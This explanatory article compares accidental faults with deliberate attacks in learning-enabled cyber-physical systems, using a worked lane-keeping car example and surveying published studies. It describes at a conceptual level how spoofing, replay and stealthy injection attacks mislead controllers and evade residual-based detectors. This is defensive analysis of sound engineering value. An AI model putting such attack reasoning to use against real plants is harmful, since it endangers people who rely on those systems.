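# Safety faults and security attacks in learning-enabled cyber-physical systems: why they can do the same damage, and how far they can be told apart

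## What is a learning-enabled cyber-physical system, and what makes a disturbance a fault or an attack?

A cyber-physical system is a physical machine or plant that computers control through a feedback loop. Sensors take measurements, software computes a response, motors, valves or brakes carry it out, and the sensors measure again. Cars, drones, insulin pumps and waterworks are all examples. Such a system is *learning-enabled* when at least one part of the loop is a trained model, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, give autonomous vehicles, uncrewed aircraft and robots as examples, and describe a growing use of large general-purpose models for perception, reasoning and planning.

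The information in the loop can go wrong by accident, as when a sensor ages or a radio link fades, or on purpose, as when an intruder sends false readings. The Software Engineering Institute (2024), a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, stated in a podcast summary that cyber-physical systems "often cannot distinguish faults from attacks", but gave no data. To judge this claim, we need to look more closely at the loop and be careful with the words "fault" and "attack", which engineers use in different ways.

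### The loop and its notation

The *plant* is the physical thing being controlled, for example a car on a road. A *sensor* measures it, and a *link* (a cable, a data bus or a radio channel) carries the reading to the computer. An *estimator* on the computer combines the reading with a mathematical model of the plant to make a best guess of what the plant is doing. The *controller* turns that guess into a command, and the *actuator* applies the command to the plant. This cycle repeats, often many times a second.

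Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of nearly two decades of research on how such systems withstand trouble, writes the loop in standard symbols. Time runs in steps k. The state xₖ holds whatever describes the plant at that moment, uₖ is the command and yₖ the reading. For a car that keeps its lane, x could be the distance from the lane's centre and u the steering angle. In the simplest, linear case

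xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ

The matrix A describes how the plant moves on its own, B how commands change it, and C which parts of the state the sensor measures. The terms w and v are ordinary noise, such as gusts of wind and small measurement errors.

The controller never receives x itself. It works from an estimate x̂ₖ, which the estimator predicts from earlier readings and commands. When a new reading arrives, the estimator compares it with the reading that the model predicted. The difference is the *residual*:

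rₖ = yₖ − Cx̂ₖ

A common type of estimator then updates its estimate with x̂ₖ₊₁ = Ax̂ₖ + Buₖ + Lrₖ, where the gain L sets how far one unexpected reading moves the estimate. A high gain makes the estimator follow the sensor closely, even when the sensor is wrong.

Many alarms are also based on the residual. In *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) place a detector next to the controller. It raises an alarm when the residual exceeds a threshold, which the designer sets to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. Because it sits there, the detector has access only to the commands the controller computed and the readings that arrived, which may differ from those the sensor sent.

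A trained model can sit at several points in this loop. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2023), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, describe the usual vehicle pipeline as perception, localization, planning and control. In their example, an uncrewed aircraft that taxis by itself, the learned components act as sensors inside the perception stage. In designs like this, a network takes in an image and outputs a number, such as the distance from a centreline, which the rest of the loop uses as y. A disturbance can therefore enter through either the image or the number.

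*Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) splits a learned controller into a machine-learning algorithm and a control algorithm that uses the first algorithm's output to select the treatment. The safety argument for the control algorithm assumes that this output is correct. A corrupted reading can therefore invalidate the argument without altering the control algorithm.

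In other systems, the network is the controller and maps x̂ to u, or an end-to-end network maps camera images directly to steering commands. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, built a small remote-controlled car, DeepNNCar, to test safeguards for learned components that do perception-based control. An end-to-end network need not compute an explicit x̂, so an engineer who wants a residual has to run a separate model of the plant beside it. Zheng and colleagues point out that uncertainty can get lost at each boundary between the parts of a system, and that strong results for one model do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly.

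### Faults, errors, failures and attacks

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines much of the vocabulary for things going wrong in computers. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

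Faults, errors and failures form a chain that repeats at each level, because a component's failure is a fault for whatever depends on it. For example, a crack in a position sensor's solder joint is a fault that lies dormant until vibration opens it. The wrong voltage that results inside the sensor is an error. When the sensor outputs a wrong reading, it has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the estimator. This fault causes an error in x̂ and perhaps, some seconds later, causes the car to leave its lane.

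Bulusu ties the same words more closely to the loop, defining a fault as a signal in a sensor, an actuator or the software that departs from what it should be. If the state estimate goes wrong as a result, that is an error, and a failure occurs when errors break a condition that safety or the mission depends on. This small shift matters for diagnosis because an instrument might measure a deviation in a signal, while someone has to infer a cause.

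Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and security as a combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability, with authorization as the test. On those definitions, a car that hits a wall because someone falsified its position has failed in both safety and security. People often divide the field by intent instead, treating unintended harm as a matter of safety and intended harm as a matter of security, which is a workable way to split duties between two teams.

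In their taxonomy a malicious act is simply one class of fault. They sort faults by eight two-way criteria:

- whether the fault arose in development or in use
- whether it lies inside or outside the system
- whether it is natural or human-made
- whether it affects hardware or software
- whether someone meant harm
- whether the act was deliberate
- whether it came from accident or incompetence
- whether it is permanent or transient

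Eight such choices give 256 combinations. Avižienis and colleagues consider 31 of them likely and exclude others because, for example, a natural fault has no objective. In this scheme, an attack is "a malicious external fault". It usually needs a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that lets the external fault do harm. Avižienis and colleagues see an obvious similarity between an intruder who exploits a flaw and physical interference that gets in through a lack of shielding.

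The criteria for harm and for deliberateness are separate because people can cause damage through deliberate acts without wanting to. An operator who breaks a procedure to get through an unforeseen situation, for example, acts deliberately and may cause damage, but the fault is nonmalicious because the operator did not intend the damage. A disturbance is therefore an attack because of the objective behind it, which seldom leaves a trace in the hardware. *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ratasich, Khalid and colleagues, 2018) gives examples for the 2004 classes and lists accidental and malicious faults together. Its physical faults include worn connectors and radiation as well as jamming and a short circuit produced by an attacker, and its interaction faults include both message collisions and spoofing.

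A single word for both causes is awkward when the aim is to tell them apart. It is clearer to use *fault* only for a deviation that nobody intended and *attack* for one that someone causes on purpose to mislead or disrupt the system. *Disturbance* can then mean either, when the cause is unknown or does not matter.

Bulusu's scheme gives each disturbance a single label that records cause and effect separately. *Origin* is unintentional, adversarial or "control-semantic", which means that the software's model no longer matches the machine. *Layer* is where the disturbance first appears: the physical process, sensors, estimator, controller, firmware or network. *Effect* is value corruption, timing perturbation or model mismatch. Satellite-navigation spoofing is labelled (adversarial, sensor, value corruption). A drifting position sensor would be labelled (unintentional, sensor, value corruption),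 which differs only in origin, and no instrument measures origin directly.

The scheme is one author's proposal in a preprint, and its Origin axis is not entirely consistent. Bulusu classifies a change in a drone's payload as control-semantic in the summary, but later in the paper describes it as an attack on the drone's dynamics. This inconsistency doesn't undermine the separation of origin from effect, which is the useful part of the scheme.

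### Five disturbances and their accidental twins

For readings, a single extra term covers most cases:

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ + δₖ

In normal operation δ is zero. Bulusu introduces it to represent attacks on sensors, but it can also represent accidental deviations. Similarly, Teixeira and colleagues model a physical attack on the plant with the same signal that engineers use for faults.

A *sensor fault* is an unintentional disturbance that arises when wear, temperature, vibration or electrical interference acts on the sensor itself. δ is constant for a bias and grows slowly for drift. A frozen sensor repeats one value whatever the plant does, and during a noise burst δ varies randomly for a while. Drift is especially dangerous because, as Bulusu notes, it may go unnoticed until the controller reaches its limits or starts to oscillate.

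*Spoofing* feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. The spoofer must control what physically reaches the sensor but needs no access to the computers behind it. Bulusu's examples include counterfeit satellite signals, laser pulses that add objects to a lidar scan, and sound that biases a drone's gyroscope. The spoofer chooses the shape of δ, within what the sensor will accept. If the false position moves slowly away from the true one, the readings can look just like those of a drifting sensor.

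In a *replay* attack, the attacker substitutes recorded readings for current ones, so the controller receives yₖ₋T, the reading from T steps ago. Teixeira and colleagues measure attackers by what they know about the system, what data they can read and what they can alter. In their terms, replay requires no knowledge of the plant, only the ability to read and later overwrite the same channels. The readings are plausible because the plant produced them earlier. According to Bulusu, the Stuxnet malware recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor data from Iranian centrifuges and played them back to the operators while it drove the machines to destructive speeds. Replaying only some of the channels is riskier for the attacker, since the untouched sensors may contradict the old data. The same substitution can happen by accident when a data logger or gateway resends stored messages, for instance after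 a restart.

A *data drop* is a reading that never arrives. The computer has to fill the gap, and Teixeira and colleagues model a typical rule, which is to keep the last value received. Under that rule, a blocked link and a frozen sensor give the controller the same input. An attacker who blocks the link must be able to disrupt the channel, but doesn't need a model of the plant or the ability to read the data. The gap is easy to notice, but Teixeira and colleagues add that engineers may mistake the attack for a poor network.

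Cetinkaya, Ishii and Hayakawa (2016), in *Networked Control under Random and Malicious Packet Losses*, describe random and malicious losses with one condition. They count the failed exchanges L(k) among the first k attempts and require a ratio ρ for which the probabilities P[L(k) > ρk] have a finite sum over all k. In effect, the share of failures must eventually stay at or below ρ. Random losses meet the condition for any ρ above the highest loss probability per attempt. Losses caused by an attacker who can block only a limited share of attempts in the long run meet it for any ρ above that share. Cetinkaya and colleagues derive their stability conditions from this description, so the guarantee does not depend on what caused the losses. They also observe that an attacker may randomize the blocking to imitate congestion or channel noise.

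A *stealthy injection* is a false signal designed to evade a particular detector. It shifts the estimate, which leads the controller to shift the plant, but it changes the residual too little to trigger the alarm. It can enter at the sensor or on the link. According to Bulusu, the attacker must know the matrices A and C to work out what the estimator will predict. Teixeira and colleagues show that how much the attacker must know depends on the attack. A constant offset that builds up gradually requires only limited knowledge of the model and no information about the current state. What they call a covert attack requires full knowledge of the plant, controller and detector, and no detector in their framework can expose it.

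| Disturbance | What happens to the readings | Point of entry | What its author must know or control | Accidental twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | Bias, drift, one frozen value or a noise burst | Sensor | No author | Itself an accident |
| Spoofing | A false signal replaces or distorts the real one | Physical world, ahead of the sensor | The signal that reaches the sensor | Drift, if the false signal moves slowly |
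| Replay | Old readings replace current ones | Link | Power to read and alter the same channels; no model of the plant | A logger that resends old data |
| Data drop by blocking | Readings do not arrive | Link | Power to block the channel; no model of the plant | A radio fade or a congested network |
| Stealthy injection | A false signal keeps the detector's statistic at its normal level | Sensor or link | Power to alter readings, and partial to full knowledge of plant and detector | No routine twin |

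Engineers list most of these effects even when they have no intruder in mind. *Requirements on E2E* (2020), from AUTOSAR, a partnership that standardizes software for cars, lists the communication faults that a safe vehicle network has to deal with. They include repetition, loss, delay and insertion of information, blocked access to a channel, and "masquerading", in which a receiver accepts non-authentic information as authentic. The sources given for these faults are software faults, random hardware faults and transient influences such as vibration or electromagnetic interference, and do not include an adversary.

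The protection in that specification also responds to the effect. In its worked example, a receiver expects a message every 20 milliseconds and has 160 milliseconds to detect a problem. It may use a stored value only while that value is less than eight cycles old. After that, the application switches to a safe reaction, such as a degraded mode. The same limit applies whether a tunnel or a jammer blocked the link.

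Avižienis and colleagues call errors *similar* when the detection mechanisms in use cannot distinguish them, and the term suits the pairs in the table. Similar errors generally come from a common cause, but independent faults, especially omissions, can also produce them.

Stealthy injection is the exception, because the attacker adjusts it to stay below the detector's alarm threshold. A slow sensor drift can also stay below the threshold, but only because its size and rate happen to be small enough, and it would not change if an engineer installed a different detector.

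## Why can a fault and an attack do the same damage?

A controller computes each command from the readings it has received so far, as uₖ = π(y₀, …, yₖ), where π is whatever program the controller runs. Suppose two identical cars start at the same point in their lanes and meet the same gusts of wind. The first has an ageing position sensor that reads 1 m too far to the right. The second has a healthy sensor, but an intruder shifts every reading 1 m to the right on its way to the controller. At the first step, both controllers receive the same reading, so they compute the same command and both cars move to the same position. The 1 m error is still the same in both cars, so their next readings are equal too. This repeats at every later step, and the two cars drift out of their lanes together.

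This argument holds for any form of π. A neural network may respond oddly to an unusual reading, but it responds the same way whether a fault or an attack caused that reading.

The argument holds only if the fault and the attack give the controller the same information and put the same physical forces on the plant. The information includes any second sensor or timestamp that the controller uses. If an intruder pushes the car sideways while holding its readings at normal values, the controller gives its normal commands, but the push still changes where the car goes.

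Some designs make use of the fact that faults and attacks can do the same damage. In the doctoral dissertation *Deep Learning-Based, Passive Fault Tolerant Control*, Wardell (2020) based a learned controller on a classification of the effects of attacks, so that it could keep working through both attacks and faults.

### The same added term in both equations

Besides the error δ in the readings, the general loop needs a term η for disturbances that act on the plant itself:

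xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + wₖ + ηₖ

yₖ = Cxₖ + vₖ + δₖ

Here η is an unwanted push on the plant or its actuators. Like δ, it does not record who or what produced it.

In *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, Roy and Dey (2023) represent both faults and attacks with a single unknown input, η. If a component fails, η = Ef, where f is the size of the fault and the matrix E describes which states it affects. If an intruder alters the command, η = Bα, where α is what the intruder adds to the command and B is the matrix through which every command acts. They assume that a fault and an attack never occur together and that nobody falsifies the sensor readings at the same time.

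An attacker can copy a fault exactly if some attack signal α makes Bα, the attack's effect on the plant, equal to Ef, the fault's effect. Roy and Dey call this a fault-mimicking attack and give the formula α = B†Ef, where B† is a generalized inverse of B. The formula always yields an α, but the copy is exact only if the actuators can push the plant in the same direction as the fault. The actuators in their simulated two-state plant cannot, because B = (3, 2) and E = (2, 5) point in different directions. The simulated attack drives both states to 1, while the fault alone would push them towards about 0.33 and 1.25 as it grows towards a size of 5. A car described only by its sideways position has just one direction to move in, so an attacker who controls the steering can copy any sideways push.

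Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The system dynamics analysis, resilient and fault-tolerant control for cyber-physical systems*, also write faults and attacks as added terms, but they find the usual conclusion, that similar equations make the two hard to separate, "less convincing". In their model, faults act on the plant and its sensors, while attacks alter the messages between the plant and a distant control station. They place a monitor beside the plant, where it receives each command as it arrives and each sensor reading before anyone can change it. If an intruder falsifies a command, the plant responds as the model predicts and the monitor's residual stays normal, but if a component wears out, the plant departs from the model and the residual changes. A later paper, *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026), likewise derives that faults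 act on the residual part of the signals, which is separate from the loop's normal response.

The model's mathematics is sound, but it separates disturbances by where they enter the system, which only partly indicates intent. A spoofed satellite signal falls under the fault term because it enters at the sensor, while a broken gateway that garbles messages falls under the attack term because it acts on the link. In both cases, the controller receives a single number that already contains the error.

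### A car with one position sensor

A small example shows how much damage follows. Let x be the car's sideways distance from the centre of its lane in metres, positive to the right, and let one step last 0.1 seconds:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + wₖ

yₖ = xₖ + vₖ

uₖ = −0.5x̂ₖ

The controller's command u is the sideways distance the car should move in one step. The gusts w have a variance of 0.01 m² (a standard deviation of 0.10 m), and the sensor noise v has a variance of 0.02 m² (a standard deviation of 0.14 m). A car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has (3.5 − 1.8)/2 = 0.85 m to spare on each side. The model leaves out the car's heading and any steering delay, so a real car would take longer to leave its lane.

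The estimator is a Kalman filter, a standard method that weighs the uncertainty of its own prediction against the noise of the sensor. Let P be the variance of the prediction error. Each reading reduces P by P²/(P + 0.02), and the next gust adds 0.01. In the steady state these two amounts balance:

P²/(P + 0.02) = 0.01

The positive solution is P = 0.02 m². The residual then has a variance of 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 m², so its standard deviation is 0.2 m. The gain is 0.02/0.04 = 0.5. Li and colleagues use the matrix form of the same equations for their fault detector.

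With these numbers the estimator becomes very simple:

x̂ₖ₊₁ = x̂ₖ + uₖ + 0.5(yₖ − x̂ₖ) = 0.5yₖ

Each command is therefore minus a quarter of the previous reading, and the whole loop fits on one line:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 0.25yₖ₋₁ + wₖ

In normal operation, the car's position varies around the centre with a standard deviation of 0.18 m, and the reading varies with a standard deviation of 0.23 m. The car touches a line in about three of every million steps.

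### What each disturbance does to the car

Suppose the sensor suddenly starts reading 1 m too far to the right. The controller steers left until the reading averages zero. Since the reading is now x + 1, that happens when the car is 1 m left of centre. Averaged over the noise, the car's position k steps after the bias appears is −1 + (k + 1)/2ᵏ.

| Time since the bias appeared | Average true position | Average reading |
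|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 1.00 m |
| 0.2 s | −0.25 m | 0.75 m |
| 0.4 s | −0.69 m | 0.31 m |
| 0.6 s | −0.89 m | 0.11 m |
| 1.0 s | −0.99 m | 0.01 m |

After 0.6 seconds the average car is over the line. After one second the reading is back at its set point, because the feedback has moved the car to remove the error from the reading. To an operator who looked at the readings a few seconds later, the car would seem well centred.

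The bias can also grow slowly, by 0.02 m a step, until it reaches 1 m after five seconds. The car follows it with a lag of 0.08 m and crosses the line after about 4.7 seconds. While the bias grows, the reading averages only 0.08 m, about a third of its normal standard deviation, and the residual averages 0.04 m, a fifth of its normal standard deviation. The car ends up in the same place as before. Either a drifting sensor or a patient spoofer could produce this ramp.

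A constant push on the car itself has a different effect from a sensor error. If a misaligned wheel, or an intruder in the steering, moves the car 0.05 m to the right at every step, the car settles 0.2 m right of centre, where the command cancels the push. The reading also averages 0.2 m. Feedback therefore reduces this kind of error, and the readings show what remains. With a sensor error, feedback moves the car off centre by the full amount of the error, and the readings don't show it.

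Random errors do less harm than constant ones because successive commands partly cancel. If interference raises the sensor noise from 0.14 m to 1 m, the standard deviation of the car's position rises to 0.46 m, and the car has about a 7 percent chance of being over a line at any given moment.

When a sensor freezes at zero, every command is zero and no such averaging occurs. The position becomes a random walk, in which each gust adds to the sum of the earlier ones. The variance grows by 0.01 m² a step, so after 100 steps (ten seconds) it is about 1 m², for a standard deviation of about 1 m. By then, roughly seven cars in ten will have crossed a line at least once.

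A sensor stuck at zero is a mild case. If it sticks at 0.2 m instead, which is an ordinary reading, the controller moves the car 0.05 m to the left at every step, and the car crosses the left-hand line after about two seconds.

Total data loss leads to one of these two outcomes, depending on how the computer fills the gap. If the estimator continues from its own predictions, its estimate halves at each step and soon reaches zero, which leaves the same random walk of about 1 m. If the computer keeps the last reading, as in the rule Teixeira and colleagues model, the car behaves as if the sensor were stuck at that value.

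Replay is worse than silence in this example. The recorded readings and the resulting commands look normal, but the commands correct gusts that blew during the recording. The present gusts go uncorrected and build up into a random walk with a variance of about 1 m² after 100 steps. The old corrections add a second, independent random walk of about the same size, so the total variance is about 2 m² and the standard deviation is about 1.4 m. Looping a short recording is worse still, because each pass repeats the same net movement. If an intruder plays a five-second recording twice, the standard deviation after ten seconds is about 1.7 m.

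| Disturbance | A possible accident | A possible attack | Offset after ten seconds | Chance that the car is over a line at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 m on average, standard deviation 0.18 m | 0.0003% |
| 1 m bias, sudden or ramped over five seconds | Loose mounting or drift | Spoofed position | 1 m on average, standard deviation 0.18 m | 79% |
| Noise of 1 m | Electrical interference | Injected noise | 0 m on average, standard deviation 0.46 m | 7% |
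| Sensor frozen at zero, or total loss with prediction only | Failed sensor or radio | Constant false reading or blocked link | 0 m on average, standard deviation about 1 m | 40% |
| Replay of normal data | Logger that resends old messages | Deliberate replay | 0 m on average, standard deviation about 1.4 m | 55% |

The chances in the last column are calculated for normally distributed noise. They depend on the numbers chosen for the gusts and the lane, but each row's chance applies to both the accident and the attack.

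### What an attacker can do that a fault cannot

An attacker does not always gain much by designing a false signal carefully. In this loop, a reading that is too far right moves the car left and never causes a later swing to the right. A false signal that stays within 1 m of the truth can therefore shift the car's average path by at most 1 m, and a constant bias of 1 m already does that. A loose sensor mounting can cause such a bias, and so shift the path as far as the best-designed attack signal of the same size.

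The attacker, however, can choose when to act. A 1 m bias puts the car over the line in about 0.6 seconds, so the attacker can wait until a truck is alongside, whereas a sensor fails regardless of the traffic. Bulusu describes adversarial disturbances as often precise and intermittent, which makes them hard to distinguish from ordinary ones by statistics alone.

The attacker can also respond to what the car does. An attacker who knows the car's true position and controls its position readings can report a steady −0.2 m, which moves the car 0.05 m to the right at every step. After 20 steps, when the car is about 1 m off centre, the attacker can start reporting the true position minus 1 m, and the controller then holds the car there against the gusts. If a sensor froze at −0.2 m, the car would move in the same way but would not stop there. The attack that Roy and Dey simulate responds in a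 similar way, because its formula subtracts the controller's current command u and so replaces it with the attacker's command.

Li and colleagues separate signals that an attacker simply adds from those that depend on the commands and readings. An added signal shifts where the plant goes, whereas a dependent one also changes the feedback and may make the loop unstable. For example, an attacker could multiply every reading by a constant factor. The lane-keeping loop stays stable for any factor between 0 and 4. If the attacker reverses the sign of the readings, a factor of −1, the controller steers away from the centre, and the offset grows by about 21 percent a step until the car leaves the lane, typically within a second. A technician can also cause this by accident, by fitting a sensor the wrong way round.

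An attacker can also coordinate changes to several sensors. If the car had a second position sensor, a 1 m bias in one would produce a 1 m disagreement between them. An intruder who controls both can avoid this disagreement by adding the same bias to each at the same moment, but two independent faults would rarely match in size, direction and timing. *Integrated Approach to Diagnostics of Failures and Cyber-Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (2022) describes an attack as a set of "cyber-faults", each affecting one signal or component. Engineers diagnosing faults often assume that only one thing has broken, because several independent failures at once are unlikely, but that assumption is usually false during an attack.

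The damage also depends on which sensors give false readings. In a simulated plant with four connected water tanks, *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) found that false readings from tanks 1 and 2 did significant damage compared with false readings from tank 4. Falsifying the sensors of tanks 2 and 4, whose levels affect each other, did more harm than falsifying those of tanks 1 and 4, which share a pump. An attacker can choose the most harmful pair, while wear would affect that pair only by chance. A design that survives each single failure may therefore not survive the worst combination. This matters for older safety work because, as Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo observe in *Control-Theoretic Methods for Cyberphysical Security* (2015), research on fault-tolerant control deals mainly with generic or accidental faults.

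### Experiments with faults and attacks on the same plant

A direct way to test the argument is to run one plant several times and change only the disturbance. Werth (2014) did this in simulation for a master's thesis at Vanderbilt University, *Towards distinguishing between cyber-attacks and faults in cyber-physical systems*. He built a small network with several routers in OMNeT++ and INET, which are tools for simulating computer networks. One node ran the plant, another ran the controller, and every reading and command crossed the network between them. Werth ran this loop under normal conditions, with faults and with attacks, and compared the symptoms in the physical system and in the network.

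Werth assumed that faults and attacks can have similar or different effects, and designed the study to allow for both. If a fault and an attack delay or change the same messages in the same way, the controller receives the same input, though the traffic around those messages may still differ. Werth also tested whether a simple learned classifier could identify the cause. Because the study simulated one small control loop, it cannot measure how often faults and attacks have the same effects in working plants.

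The *Integrated Approach* study simulates two water tanks with a level controller and separate channels to the controller and the operator's screen. The simulator can inject both process faults and six attack scenarios. In one scenario, the attacker gradually lowered the reported water level on both channels, by 0.05 m over 100 seconds. This is the same kind of slow ramp as in the car example, and a controller that restores the reading to its set point would leave the real level 0.05 m too high. The plant's ordinary fault diagnosis raised an alarm but identified the attack as a process fault, because the two had the same signature. The study concluded that they were impossible to tell apart in this case.

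In a second scenario, the attacker repeatedly played back 200 seconds of recorded levels, flows and control signals. This time the ordinary diagnosis reported no fault. Only an additional check, which compared the control signal with a model of the controller, reacted clearly. The study counted this attack as fully distinguishable from a process fault.

The same study suggests that the order of symptoms could reveal other differences between faults and attacks. If something clogs a tank's inlet, the flow changes before the water level, which takes time to respond. An intruder who falsifies both readings can change them at the same moment, although a careful one could add the delay. The study leaves the reliability of this clue to further research.

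In *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026) simulated four oil wells with 15 instruments over 72-hour episodes, and drew the sizes of faults and attacks from the same range. A drifting or suddenly offset sensor was therefore statistically similar to a sensor under a ramp or bias attack. Their classifier labelled about 16 percent of the fault windows as attacks and 14 percent of the attack windows as faults, counting only six-hour windows in which the disturbance was large enough to observe.

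The effects differed where the simulator gave attacks more structure. Seventy percent of the simulated attacks hit two or more sensors on the same gateway, while 85 percent of the faults hit only one sensor. The median delay before detection was 1.7 hours for attacks and 7.3 hours for faults, even though their sizes came from the same range. Aljumaily and colleagues state that the simulator's assumptions determine what anyone can identify, and they used no field data. Their simulation also has no controller that acts on the false readings, so it compares symptoms but not the damage that feedback would cause.

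*AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a water-quality monitoring dataset, adds faults and attacks to real sensor records. At least one of the four sensor channels is altered in 3,568 samples (15.1 percent), including 2,368 with white noise on all four channels at once, 674 with replayed data and 439 with drift. The largest deviations came from full-scale faults, in which a channel jumps to an extreme value, rather than from attacks. A large error is therefore poor evidence of an attack, although altered recordings cannot show how a live controller would have responded.

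*Identification of Sensor Replay Attacks and Physical Faults for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Keliris and colleagues, 2021) examines a pair with less in common, a constant sensor bias and a replay attack. In its car example, the bias holds the car at a fixed distance from the centre and the replay attack lets it wander, but the readings soon look normal in both cases. Zhang and colleagues add a watermark, a small known signal, to the loop and design a version for each threat based on how it changes the system. Their method applies only to faults and attacks that meet conditions they derive, and they illustrate it with a numerical simulation.

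## How does a learned controller respond to corrupted readings?

The controller in the lane-keeping example multiplies each reading by −0.25, so a 1 m error always changes the command by 0.25 m. A trained network has no fixed gain, so the same error may barely change its command at one reading and change it sharply at another. Many such networks come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself towards those that score higher. Researchers call the resulting controller a *policy*.

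### How far a bad reading can move a command

For a controller that uses only the latest reading, a *Lipschitz constant* limits the reaction. It is the smallest number L for which every pair of readings y and y′ satisfies

|π(y) − π(y′)| ≤ L|y − y′|

Here L is the controller's steepest slope anywhere, not the estimator gain, which is also written L. If a reading is wrong by at most d, the command changes by at most L × d. For the lane-keeping car, L is 0.25 and the bound is exact. The bound depends on the size of the error but not on its cause, so it is the same for a loose sensor mounting and a spoofed position.

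*Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2024) uses error size in a similar way for a whole system. It considers sensor attacks up to a given size and divides the system's safety margin under attack by its margin without one. A ratio of 0.8 means that the attack reduces the safety margin by 20 percent. The framework is about attacks, but an accidental offset on the same sensors and within the same limit could not reduce the margin more than an attack could.

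For a network, the bound is often loose. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights W and passes the results through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero. That function never enlarges a difference, so the layer stretches a difference by at most ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Multiplying the factors for all n layers gives an upper limit:

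L ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖

This limit is easy to compute but can be much too high. For example, a network with two hidden units can copy the lane-keeping controller exactly. One unit outputs y when y is positive, the other outputs −y when y is negative, and the last layer combines them with weights of −0.25 and 0.25. The two matrix factors are √2 and 0.25√2, so their product is 0.5, twice the true value. The product is too high because it includes the case where both units respond at once, but only one responds to any given reading. If each of ten layers doubled the estimate, the result would be about a thousand times too high.

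Even the exact L may be a poor guide to typical behaviour, because it measures only the network's steepest response. A driving network may need to respond steeply near a fork, where a small change in position decides between left and right, and gently everywhere else.

### Readings outside the training data

Training shapes a network's output near the training examples. Far from them, the output depends on whatever slope the network happens to have after training. In normal driving, almost all of the lane-keeping car's readings lie within 0.7 m of the centre. A network trained only on those readings might output anything at 5 m, whether a glitch or a spoofer produced the reading. A detector that compares new readings with stored normal ones could flag the 5 m reading, but its value alone would not be enough to identify the cause.

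A combination of readings can also be unfamiliar to the controller even when each reading looks normal. For example, if a wheel-speed sensor freezes at zero while the camera shows the road moving past, the controller may never have seen that combination in training.

The Lipschitz bound still holds in these regions, but it limits only how far the command can be from the one the network would have given for the true reading, and both commands could be wrong.

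### How one wrong command leads to another

A wrong command moves the plant into a state it would not otherwise have reached. Even a correct reading of that state may be unlike the data the network was trained on, so the next command may be wrong too.

The bound can be followed around the loop. Let eₖ be the distance between a car with a corrupted sensor and an identical car with a healthy one. If we leave out the one-step delay in the lane-keeping loop, then

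eₖ₊₁ ≤ (1 + L)eₖ + Ld

so that, starting from zero, eₖ ≤ d((1 + L)ᵏ − 1). With L = 0.25 and a bias of 1 m, the bound after ten steps is 8.3 m, although the bias really shifts the car by no more than 1 m. The calculation includes the size of each change in the command but not its direction, and the fixed gain always steers back towards the position where the reading is zero.

A network may fail to make this correction for readings outside its training data. Suppose the sensor freezes at −0.7 m for six steps and then recovers. The fixed gain, and a network that matches it for readings between −0.7 m and 0.7 m, both move the car 1.05 m to the right and over the line. The fixed gain then steers the car back. If the network's output happens to be close to zero outside that range, the car stays over the line unless gusts push it back, even though every reading is now correct.

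In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) moved a simulated machine slightly off its normal path at one moment, then let the learned controller continue. For a one-legged hopping robot, changes of at most 0.001 in its state variables caused some falls, even though the robot's controllers had trained in simulators with added randomness that imitated sensor noise.

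Late or missing readings give errors time to build up. In a simulator without randomness, a controller can work out the present state from an old reading and the commands it has issued since. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) added random noise to those commands and found that performance then declined more noticeably as the delay grew. A dropped reading likewise leaves the controller to work from an older one.

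The harm a delay does also depends on the task. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods meant to make controllers robust. In its tests, delays cut one simulated walking robot's score by about two-thirds, because a late command makes a balancing robot fall rather than walk more slowly.

### Controllers with memory

Some networks carry an internal memory from one step to the next, which lets them smooth out noise or keep track of something they can no longer see. It also prolongs the effect of a bad reading. Take a simple memory h that keeps nine-tenths of its old value and adds a tenth of the new reading:

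hₖ = 0.9hₖ₋₁ + 0.1yₖ

A single 1 m error changes h by 0.1 m at first and by 0.035 m ten steps later. These changes sum to 1 m over time, so the memory spreads the error out without removing it. A trained memory follows no such simple rule and may hold an error for longer or enlarge it.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four versions of Dreamer, a family of controllers that learn an internal simulator, or *world model*, from camera images. They used 20 simulated tasks, including moving objects with a robot arm, balancing and walking. The attacker had full access to the network and could change each pixel by a limited amount. Some attacks altered every frame, while others altered only the first or second half of a run, or one frame in every few.

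Early or frequent changes were especially harmful. Attacks aimed at the memory could do as much damage as attacks aimed directly at the command. Smoothing or compressing the images gave limited protection against attackers who accounted for it. A camera glitch at start-up can corrupt the memory in the same way, but an accidental error is less likely to persist.

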